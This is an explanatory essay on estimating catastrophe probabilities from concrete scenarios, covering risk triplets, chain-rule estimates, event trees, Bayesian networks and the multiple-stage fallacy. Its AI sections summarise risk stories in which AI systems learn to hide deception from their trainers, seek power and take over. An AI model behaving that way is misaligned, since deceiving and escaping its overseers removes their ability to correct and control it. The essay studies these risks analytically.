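# Estimating the probability of catastrophe from concrete scenarios, and updating the overall estimate

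## What a scenario can say about the chance of catastrophe

In risk analysis, a scenario is a specific sequence of events that ends in an outcome whose probability somebody wants to know, such as a reactor meltdown, a war or a long blackout. Engineers, military planners, forecasters and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) all write scenarios. The disasters they study are rare, and some have never happened, so there are often no past cases to count. A scenario partly makes up for the missing record, but it is harder to determine how much people can learn from it about the probability of the disaster as a whole.

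Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. "A war begins" includes every case of "a war begins over a shipping dispute", so the second description cannot be more likely than the first. People often judge the more detailed description to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, argue that each detailed scenario has, as a matter of logic, an "infinitesimal likelihood" of occurring. By this reasoning, a careful analyst would keep scenarios vague.

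Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, but it also lets people check it. An engineer has nothing specific to inspect if she is told only that the grid might fail, but if she is told that it fails because the operator cannot replace its burnt-out transformers in time, she can count the spares. The Hudson Institute, a think tank founded by the strategist Herman Kahn, made this case for detail early on. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the institute, argues that analysts who keep to abstractions examine no details because no particular set seems worth the effort, although a close look at even a few arbitrarily chosen cases can help a great deal.

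### A blackout as the running example

Suppose a regulator asks how likely it is that a national grid will lose most of its supply for more than two weeks at some point in the next 20 years. Engineers who know the grid put the overall chance at 10% before working through any specific scenarios. They then list three: a solar storm, a cyberattack and an ice storm. This example and all its figures are invented.

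In this scenario, a catastrophe is the loss of most of the supply for more than two weeks. Any estimate has to start with a threshold like this, because the word "catastrophe" doesn't specify a scale of harm. In writing on AI, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. A two-week blackout in one country could well fall short of that threshold. The period matters as much as the threshold. A 10% chance over 20 years is the same as a chance of about 0.5% a year if every year is equally dangerous, so two people who quote those figures may agree.

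A *scenario* is one story that ends in the catastrophe. For example, a solar storm in March burns out many of the grid's large transformers, the operator runs through its spares, and the manufacturers cannot deliver more for months. A *route* is the set of all scenarios that reach the catastrophe by the same main means. The solar-storm route includes the March scenario and every other scenario in which a solar storm keeps most of the country dark for long enough. The *total risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens by any route within the stated period, and the engineers' 10% is an estimate of it.

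Two terms from probability theory complete the set. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. In an ordinary week the chance that the operator runs out of spare transformers is negligible; after a storm has destroyed dozens of them, it may be close to certain. Every step in a scenario has a probability of this conditional kind, its *step probability*, which takes all the earlier steps as having happened. For two steps A and B the rule is

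P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the second factor can never exceed 1, a further step can lower the product or leave it alone but cannot raise it.

Events are *mutually exclusive* when no two of them can both happen. Routes must be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to add up to the probability that at least one of them happens. Attackers might strike during an ice storm, and a single blackout could then be counted under both routes. The grid might also fail twice in 20 years, once by each route. The engineers can prevent both kinds of double counting by counting only the first blackout that meets the threshold and assigning it to the event that started it.

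### Risk as a set of triplets

Most quantitative work on such questions goes back to a definition by two engineering consultants. A risk analysis, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole list:

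R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick deliberately chose a list over a single number. Many people define risk as probability times consequence, but they thought this misleading because multiplying equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. They preferred "probability and consequence". To summarise the list, they sorted it by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst entry. The running total at each level of damage is the chance of suffering at least that much, and the graph of these totals is the risk curve.

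Total risk, as defined for the grid, is the height of that curve at the chosen threshold. It is convenient to estimate, but it excludes ten-day blackouts, and a six-month blackout counts the same as one of fifteen days.

The entries in the list are really categories of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick, who call them scenarios, point out that "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They ask the analyst to choose categories that are mutually exclusive. Using categories makes the puzzle about detail less serious. The March storm has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, but the solar-storm route covers all the variants and may have a chance worth planning for.

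An obvious objection is that no list is complete. Critics had raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known assessment of accidents at American nuclear power plants from 1975: the possible scenarios are infinite in number, any analysis is finite, and the danger may lie in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added one more category to the list, "other", for everything not already on it. For the grid this gives

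total risk = P(solar storm) + P(cyberattack) + P(ice storm) + P(any other route).

The size of the last term, the *unlisted remainder*, is hard to judge, and so is the completeness of the list. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) found no consensus in that field even on what counts as a comprehensive set of scenarios.

The probability of a single scenario sets a lower bound on the total. If the engineers come to believe that the March story alone has a 1% chance, the total risk cannot be below 1%. But a tiny probability for the March story is compatible with almost any total, because the rest of the solar-storm route, the other two routes and the unlisted remainder also add to the risk. The engineers can also use the sum to check whether their judgements are consistent. If the four terms come to 4% and they still put the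 overall risk at 10%, at least one of their judgements has to change, though they can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

The definition is still in use. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to an American report on nuclear plants, adopts the triplets as its working definition, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* teaches them to engineering students with the extra category included. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), however, calls the basic definition too vague to support an analysis alone. It argues that most analysts treat likelihood as a probability and consequence as a single number without explaining why, although the original definition specifies neither. The criticism seems fair, and it is easy to answer for a question like the regulator's. The threshold settles what counts as a consequence,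 since each scenario either crosses it or does not, but the likelihood needs more care.

### What 10% means for something that happens once

The engineers' 10% expresses their confidence that a blackout will happen. It cannot be a count of how often such periods end in one, because the next 20 years will happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, which measures somebody's state of knowledge and applies to one-time events as well. To define a scale for probability, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, thoroughly mixed. A 10% probability of blackout means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as the typical "one shot" case, where likelihood can only mean confidence.

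Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick tell of a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They still held that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence would have to give the same probability, and Kaplan concluded that an analyst should ask experts for their evidence and never for their opinion. No real panel is perfectly rational, but the ideal explains why the engineers may spend a month studying the solar storm and change their estimate from 10% to 7% or 13%, even though nothing about the grid has changed. The probability measures what they know about the grid, and a month of study can change that.

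Such an estimate can still be badly wrong, and with rare events nobody may notice. Forecasters are well calibrated when the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Wright and Goodwin suggest that weather forecasters can achieve this because they predict often and soon learn whether they were right. People who judge the chance of an unprecedented event get no such feedback, so they may be unable to arrive at a calibrated probability or to tell whether they have. One possible bias is to treat such an event as having no chance at all. Wright and Goodwin give the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial collapse of 2008 as examples of events that took most people by surprise.

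Analysts of rare disasters turn from counting to scenarios mainly because an event with no record of its own may consist of steps that do have records. Nuclear risk studies, for example, build scenarios from failures of valves, pumps and power supplies, and their basic inputs are the failure rates of those components. The invented grid may never have had a two-week blackout, but its operator can look up how many spare transformers it holds and how long the last order took to arrive. The Hudson Institute made the looser claim that scenarios are artificial "case histories" that make up to some degree for the shortage of real ones. The qualification "to some degree" matters because an invented case contains only what its author put into it. The engineers can use it to decide what to check, but it adds no evidence until someone has checked.

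### Scenarios with and without numbers

Much of the scenario writing in business and government is *scenario planning*, in which an organisation tests its plans against several different futures rather than estimating how probable they are. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as assessing the impact of a small number of distinct, plausible futures. In the common version that Wright and Goodwin set out, a team picks the two clusters of issues that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty, imagines two outcomes for each, and writes up the four combinations as stories. The team then asks whether its strategy would survive in all four. The oil company Shell, the best-known user of the method, insists that its scenarios are not statements of what will probably happen.

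The history of scenario planning helps to explain the reluctance to give scenarios probabilities. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn began the practice in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. His scenarios were hypothetical paths to nuclear war, and he saw no use for probabilities. In the 1970s, planners at Shell and General Electric changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events to a future state of affairs, however the world might reach it. General Electric's team attached rough probabilities to its scenarios. Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to, because numbers would have made the scenarios look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. *Living in the Futures* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) gives a slightly different account, in which the American approach came to emphasise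 probability. The two accounts may be compatible, because Millett also records that two of Kahn's RAND colleagues later developed a partly quantitative method.

Wack's successors gave further reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is, and the least likely future is sometimes the one that most needs attention. Millett disagreed. He had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that uses probabilities, so he had a stake in the matter. He argued that people weight scenarios even when nobody writes the weights down. They drift towards the stories they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking and the firm's culture, and asking for a number makes them explain their reasoning.

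Whether scenarios need probabilities depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether its fuel would last through a long blackout can test its plan against the solar storm, the cyberattack and the ice storm without knowing the chance of any of them. A regulator with money for either spare transformers or better network security needs at least a rough comparison of how likely the scenarios are. The regulator still couldn't get the total risk by adding up probabilities for the four stories from a planning workshop, because nobody chose them to cover all the ways the grid could fail.

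*Probabilistic risk assessment* does try to put a number on each sequence of events. It grew up largely around nuclear power, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it by the same three questions that Kaplan and Garrick asked. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, its purpose is to produce a numeric estimate of risk that shows where a plant's design and operation are strong or weak. Analysts start from the outcome they want to prevent, which for a nuclear power plant is damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They then look for initiating events, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and, as the NRC describes it, estimate how often each one occurs. Kaplan advises first writing down what happens when everything goes to plan, so that every scenario becomes a departure from the plan at an identifiable point. Scenarios that depart at different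 points can lead to the same end state, so a single catastrophe can have several routes.

In AI, scenario building and probability estimation have so far mostly been done separately. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts at estimation mostly measure what AI models can do, which is a source of risk, rather than the probability of harm. Published scenarios tend to cover one domain and don't trace the full chain from hazard to damage. They argue that a comprehensive picture requires scenarios as well as estimates, and that scenarios can't help anyone weigh one risk against another until they include estimates. The grid engineers are in much the same position, because they haven't worked through a scenario to support their 10% figure or estimated the probability of any of the three routes they named.

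## Choosing and specifying a narrow scenario

The grid engineers begin with the solar storm. "A solar storm blacks out the country" is still too vague to assign a probability to, because one engineer may picture an outage that lasts a weekend and another an outage that lasts all winter, and they would then be estimating the probabilities of different events. Before they estimate anything, they have to specify the outcome that counts, the period, the actors, the means those actors have, and what they assume about the rest of the world.

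### What to fix before estimating

The choice of outcome can change the estimated probability by a factor of ten or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts in May and June of that year. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

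Extinction, the threshold RAND researchers chose for a study of AI scenarios, is even less likely than catastrophe. Forecasters in an earlier tournament estimated the probability of both outcomes, with a population below 5,000 counted as extinction. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of the century and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Changing the threshold from catastrophe to extinction lowered each group's estimate by a factor of four to six, which is nearly as large as the gap between the groups.

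Loss of control is a separate outcome from extinction, since people could survive it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives two admittedly speculative guesses about what would happen if AIs working against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power: a chance of literal extinction of about 25%, and an expected death toll of about half of all living people. A reader who accepted those guesses and put the chance of such a takeover at 20% would put the chance of extinction through takeover at 5%.

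Some well-known estimates don't separate these outcomes. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question gives no date, and each respondent has to decide how much loss of power is as bad as extinction, so part of that spread may come from people interpreting the question differently. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is also ambiguous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

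The period and the assumed world matter too. In the institute's slow world, AI is merely a capable assistant, and the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100. In its rapid world, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and the figure for 2100 is 10%. To get an overall forecast from these numbers, somebody must also say how likely each world is. A forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100, believed that no other world was possible and gave the rapid one a 30% chance would arrive at

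0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

Who the attackers are affects both what they want and what means they have. A criminal gang that wants a ransom has a reason to let power be restored, while a foreign military may want it off for as long as possible and can spend years preparing. "A cyberattack" covers both, and an engineer can't judge whether the attackers would get past the grid's defences without knowing who they are and what they can use. A solar storm involves no attacker, but the engineers still have to decide what to assume about how other people would respond. Neighbouring countries might lend transformers, for instance, unless the same storm has left them short as well.

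### Four reasons to write a scenario

How much of this to pin down, and which version of the story to choose, depends on what the scenario is for.

A *lower-bound scenario* is meant to show that at least one route to disaster exists, so its steps should be the ones a sceptic is most likely to grant, even if the disaster would more probably happen some other way. A high probability estimate for the scenario gives a useful minimum for the total risk. A very low estimate doesn't, but it isn't evidence that the grid is safe either, because the scenario covers only one route.

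A *representative scenario* stands in for a whole route, so it has to resemble most of the other scenarios on that route. A high estimate is then a reason to worry about all of them, but a low estimate is reassuring only if the same obstacle would be present in the others. If the estimate for the solar-storm scenario is low because the operator has plenty of spare transformers, those spares would help in nearly any solar storm. But if it is low because demand is low in March, the engineers have learned nothing about the risk from a storm in January.

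Planners choose a *worst case* because of the damage it would do. If the engineers study a six-month blackout and find it surprisingly likely, the regulator's scenario, a blackout of at least two weeks, must be at least as likely, since it includes the six-month one. If they find the six-month blackout very unlikely, they still know little about the probability of a fifteen-day blackout, which takes much less to cause. A hospital that prepares for the worst case will probably cope with shorter power cuts, but perhaps not with a cyberattack that also disables its own computers.

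The last purpose is to *probe* one uncertain link and take everything else as given. The engineers might ask, "A storm has just destroyed 40 transformers. What is the chance that most of the country is still dark after two weeks?" The answer is a step probability, which they can use in any scenario that contains the same step. Even an answer of 90% would not mean that a long blackout is likely, because it is conditional on the storm. An answer of 1% would be more informative, because if every scenario on the route must include that step, the whole route can't be more than 1% likely.

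### The Treasury's attack on Ashburn

Every year, the US Treasury asks insurers a question much like a probe. Under its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but large terrorist attacks have been too rare for that. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that the Treasury has therefore asked insurers since 2017 to work out their losses from hypothetical events. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the Treasury writes a new scenario each year.

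The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 10 June 2025 in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Terrorists strike the data centres and simultaneously launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the Treasury supplies the scenario and asks for the damage, but leaves out the probability.

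The size of the loss depends on the location, the extent of the damage, the share of workers killed or injured, and how quickly cloud services are restored. The same attack on open farmland would cost insurers very little. In the scenario, cloud services return a quarter at a time, after 18 hours, 36 hours, three days and seven days. The insurers' projected losses total about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it under cyber policies, mostly because businesses that rely on the cloud would lose income. A slower restoration would probably raise the total much more than further damage to the buildings.

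Other details are there so that insurers can answer. An attack one week later would cost nearly the same, but insurers need a date to know which policies were in force. The Treasury also tells them to treat the attack as a single event, assume that the Treasury quickly certifies it as terrorism, ignore any policy exclusions for critical infrastructure, and leave out ransom payments, legal liability and fines. In a real attack, any of these might change the bill or who pays it. If the Treasury left them open, each insurer would make its own guess and the answers would be hard to compare.

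Even with all this fixed, different insurers may have described different attacks, because each has to pick the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. The $14.6 billion total could therefore be more than any single attack would cost.

Someone estimating a probability would have to treat the same details differently. This exact attack, like the March storm, has almost no chance of happening, so the estimate would have to cover similar attacks over a stated period. Certification, which the Treasury assumes, would become a step with its own probability. In their story, the engineers use the month to work out how much electricity the country needs, which helps them calculate the shortfall, but their probability should cover a storm in any month. If solar storms are equally likely all year round, counting only March storms would needlessly divide the estimate by 12.

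The Federal Insurance Office does use probabilities elsewhere in its report. It describes computer models that simulate cyberattacks thousands of times to estimate how often losses of a given size occur. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the Treasury's exercise to AI by having underwriters estimate each scenario's likelihood as well as its loss.

### Two stories about AI

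Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the risks of advanced AI, describes how companies could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. He assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Companies train their systems by trial and error and reward whatever looks good to the people checking. When a system deceives someone or steals money, its developers train it until such incidents become rare. They take this as a sign of safety, but the systems have learned to avoid getting caught. A few people raise the alarm, and each company answers that a less careful rival would overtake it if it stopped. AI systems spread through business, government and the military until they hold all the real power.

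Karnofsky made the story concrete so that readers could picture it, and he thinks the details are very unlikely to match what happens. His early systems work in customer service, for instance, only because he needed some example and thinks early uses of AI are hard to predict. The story would work equally well if those systems wrote software, but it would be much weaker if training reliably removed deception instead of hiding it. Karnofsky allows that training may work as intended. The story can therefore serve as a representative scenario for one route to catastrophe, and readers can test it by examining whether training would remove deception or hide it.

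Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubts that the most likely failure has such a step. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, written in early 2025, developers can control powerful AI well enough to give its owner a major strategic advantage, but they don't know how to control systems far beyond human ability. Moving from the first kind of system to the second takes between six months and three years, during which five dangers grow at once: war between states, large-scale misuse, a company too powerful for any government, a country too powerful for its rivals, and an AI that nobody controls. Everyone acts understandably given the pressure they are under, and at least one of the dangers ends in irreversible catastrophe. Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for catastrophe but not his median scenario overall, so a reader could agree that most AI catastrophes would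 look like this and still think catastrophe unlikely.

He finds his own story unsatisfying because he can't say which danger would come first or what people should work on to prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, makes the related argument that the risk may come from interactions between several social systems that are each slipping out of human control.

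If Hobbhahn is right, a narrow scenario can leave out what makes the world dangerous, because its author usually studies one cause and holds everything else steady. In a story about an uncontrolled AI, governments might be at peace and the company might have time to respond. In the crisis Hobbhahn describes, a war scare could leave the company no time for tests, and news of a dangerous system could make the war scare worse. An estimate that was sound for a calm world would then be too low. Good news about a single cause would also be less reassuring. If researchers showed they could keep AI under control, four of the five dangers would remain.

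A weakness of his view is that a story in which almost anything could go wrong is hard to disprove. Some of its assumptions are specific enough to check, though. Hobbhahn assumes that at least three developers stay within six months of one another and that no government passes strong regulation. One reader of the post objected that it also assumes no "warning shot", meaning an accident bad enough to change the politics. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits of AI at that point. The reader thought that dozens of deaths in one incident would alarm the public. That disagreement could become a probe: given such an incident, how likely is a major government to restrict AI within a year?

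A scenario for the kind of catastrophe Hobbhahn describes doesn't have to specify the trigger. It could specify his conditions, a deadline, and an outcome such as permanent loss of human control, and include any of the five dangers that leads to that outcome. This scenario would be much broader than Karnofsky's story, but people could still estimate its probability.

### A test for a finished specification

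A specification is usable if two readers, looking back at the end of the period, would agree on whether the scenario had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had been when a government would "crack down on AI", readers could have disagreed about whether the suspension counted. Someone who only wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all would have needed a different question from the one the institute asked.

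Cause is often harder to specify than outcome. Some of the institute's forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others saw large dangers that have little to do with AI. If a government used AI to plan a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the two groups might well disagree about whether AI had caused it, so whoever writes the specification has to state whether such a war counts. For extinction, the two readers have to be imaginary, but the test still exposes vague wording. Redwood Research's definition of extinction requires that every human be dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and as a result of it.

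The engineers' own threshold, the loss of most of the supply for more than two weeks, is still slightly ambiguous. If the power came back for a few hours on the tenth day, readers might disagree about whether there had been one long blackout or two short ones. The engineers could remove the ambiguity by writing the scenario like this: "Within the next 20 years, a solar storm destroys large transformers, the operator cannot replace enough of them in time, and the grid meets less than half of normal demand on each of at least 15 days in a row."

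## Estimating the probability of one scenario

To estimate the probability of the solar-storm scenario they have specified, the engineers break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply these probabilities. Then they check, for each step, whether the blackout could happen without it.

The multiplication relies on the chain rule, which extends the rule for two steps to any number of them. For three steps it is

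P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule holds for any events, whether or not they influence one another, because each factor already allows for everything before it.

The engineers put the chance of a large enough solar storm in the next 20 years at 12%. If one comes, they think there is a 25% chance that it damages transformers across much of the country. Given that damage, they see a 50% chance that replacement is slow enough to keep the grid below half of normal demand for at least 15 days. The result is

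0.12 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The 1.5% is for the whole solar-storm route, not just the March story.

The condition "given that damage" greatly affects the estimate. Suppose the operator's records show that replacing a failed transformer takes more than two weeks only 4% of the time, but those transformers failed one at a time, with a spare in the depot. An engineer who used that 4% would get 0.12% for the whole route, less than a tenth of the proper figure.

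Next the engineers consider whether a long blackout could happen without each step. A storm might trip the grid's protective equipment and black out the country while leaving most transformers intact. They conclude that the operator could restart the grid within days, so they keep their estimate of 1.5%. If they had given a long blackout a 2% chance even without wide damage, they would have added 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.2 percentage points, to the estimate.

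If a step depends on an attacker, its probability has to cover every attempt the attacker could make in the period. An attempt that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Even that may be too low, since attackers learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues point out.

### Trees and networks

A chain follows one path to the catastrophe, while an *event tree* also shows the paths that lead to other outcomes. It starts from an initiating event and splits at each later step, usually into "yes" and "no". For the grid, there is an 88% chance of no large storm, a 9% chance of a storm without wide damage, a 1.5% chance of wide damage that the operator repairs in time, and a 1.5% chance of the long blackout. Checking that the four probabilities add up to 100% helps catch errors. The tree also shows the regulator that near misses are as likely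 as the catastrophe.

A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its causes, which are joined with AND and OR. The engineers can use one to examine their 50% estimate for slow replacement. Replacement is slow if the operator has too few spares AND the neighbouring countries can't lend enough in time, OR if nobody can move the transformers to where they are needed. Suppose a shortage of spares is 90% likely after widespread damage, and the neighbours fail to help in half of those cases, which gives 45%. If transport is the only obstacle in another 5% of cases, the total is 50%. Engineers can also use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the outcome. Here, one is transport failure alone, and the other is a shortage of spares combined with too little help from the neighbours.

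Analysts often combine the two, using an event tree for the sequence and fault trees for the probability that each safeguard fails. A *bow-tie* diagram puts the causes of one central event on the left and its consequences on the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which the central event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers include tests for abnormal behaviour on the left and an internationally coordinated shutdown on the right.

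A *Bayesian network* is better suited to causes that affect several steps at once. It is a diagram with an arrow from each uncertain factor to whatever that factor directly influences, and a table of conditional probabilities for each. In the grid example, the strength of the storm affects both the damage at home and whether the neighbours have any transformers left to lend. Suppose half of all large storms are extreme:

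| Type of large storm | Wide damage | Slow replacement, given wide damage |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 40% | 60% |
| Less extreme | 10% | 10% |

The probability of a long blackout, given a large storm, is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 12.5%. Multiplying by the 12% chance of a large storm gives 1.5% again. An engineer who simply averaged 60% and 10% would use 35% for slow replacement and get about 1%. That is too low because wide damage is evidence that the storm was extreme. Four out of five large storms that cause wide damage are extreme, so once she assumes the damage, she should also assume that the neighbours are probably in trouble.

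### A chain of six premises about AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the chain rule to a catastrophe with no precedent: AI systems with flawed objectives might seek, and eventually gain, permanent power over people. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline.

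| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
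| Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". When he varied the inputs, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying there which premises he had changed. Modest increases could explain the change, since raising the third, fourth and fifth premises to 55%, 75% and 50% is enough to double the product.

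The 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI, so his figure shouldn't be read as a P(doom).

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilds the argument as an interactive computer model, reports a median estimate of 9.15% from the reviewers. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in ten would give an estimate above 17%. Some reviewers gave no figure for some premises because they were reluctant to accept how the argument was divided.

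### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at or near the party convention. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and six even chances multiply to 1.6%. Silver was so doubtful because he thought parties wanted reliable, electable nominees, and he found it hard to think of a candidate who did worse on both counts (extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015).

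Trump won the nomination. Silver later said that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a number that is far too small.

The result alone doesn't prove that Silver made a mistake, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes this and looks at a more specific prediction. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, because market prices also reflected how convincingly Trump had won, while Silver's figures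 took into account only that he had survived. Still, a gap that wide suggests that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were too low.

One likely cause is a failure to condition on the earlier steps. To estimate the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already survived four, and infer from that how strong the party's opposition was. Arbital suggests that even people who know to do this change their minds too little when they only imagine a surprise.

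The effect can be large. Take a forecaster who thinks there is a 90% chance that the party can resist an outsider, in which case he passes each stage with a probability of 40%, and a 10% chance that it can't, in which case he passes each with a probability of 90%. The chance of passing the first stage is 45%. If the forecaster uses 45% six times, the product is 0.8%. But if the outsider passes four stages, the forecaster should become 74% confident that the party can't resist, and the chance of passing the fifth stage rises to 77%. The correct answer for all six is

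0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 5.7%,

about seven times the careless one. The nomination rules made the real stages depend on one another too. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) observes that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the rules to tilt in his favour.

People also avoid giving steps high probabilities, which can feel overconfident, especially to those who have studied overconfidence. To reach the markets' 75%, a forecaster would need to give something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that. A forecaster who won't go above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step chain more than about 11%, even if each step's correct probability is 95% and the chain's is therefore about 60%.

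The remaining error is to treat an optional step as required, as Silver does with his last stage, the endgame. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never had to go through that stage. If a forecaster thinks a fight is 20% likely and Trump would win half of such fights, the factor for that stage should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, instead of 50%.

Arbital adds that a sceptic who wants a low estimate will be tempted to list more stages, just as someone who wants a high one can list more alternatives. Yudkowsky concluded that people should stop using the method.

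### Replies, and how to check a chain

The chain rule is a theorem, so if every step is required and every conditional probability is correct, the product is correct, however many steps there are and however small the result. If the estimate is wrong, either at least one of the probabilities is wrong or the product covers only one path when the question was about all of them.

Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing a body after death in the hope that future technology can revive the person. Kaufman answered each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For instance, he had given a low probability to brain simulation being too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have cheap, powerful computers.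 He had also considered other paths to revival, and gave the main alternative, physically reviving the body, less than 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't listing obstacles to get a low number.

He admitted that it is hard to imagine earlier steps as vividly as if they had happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. An early version of his model also included so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

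Kaufman also objected that two examples are too few to condemn a method. Businesses use the same arithmetic to predict how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, sign up and pay, and he says it works much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is good evidence for the arithmetic, but weaker evidence for chains about catastrophes, because a business can measure how many people pass each stage, whereas nobody has measured the probability of any of the later premises about AI.

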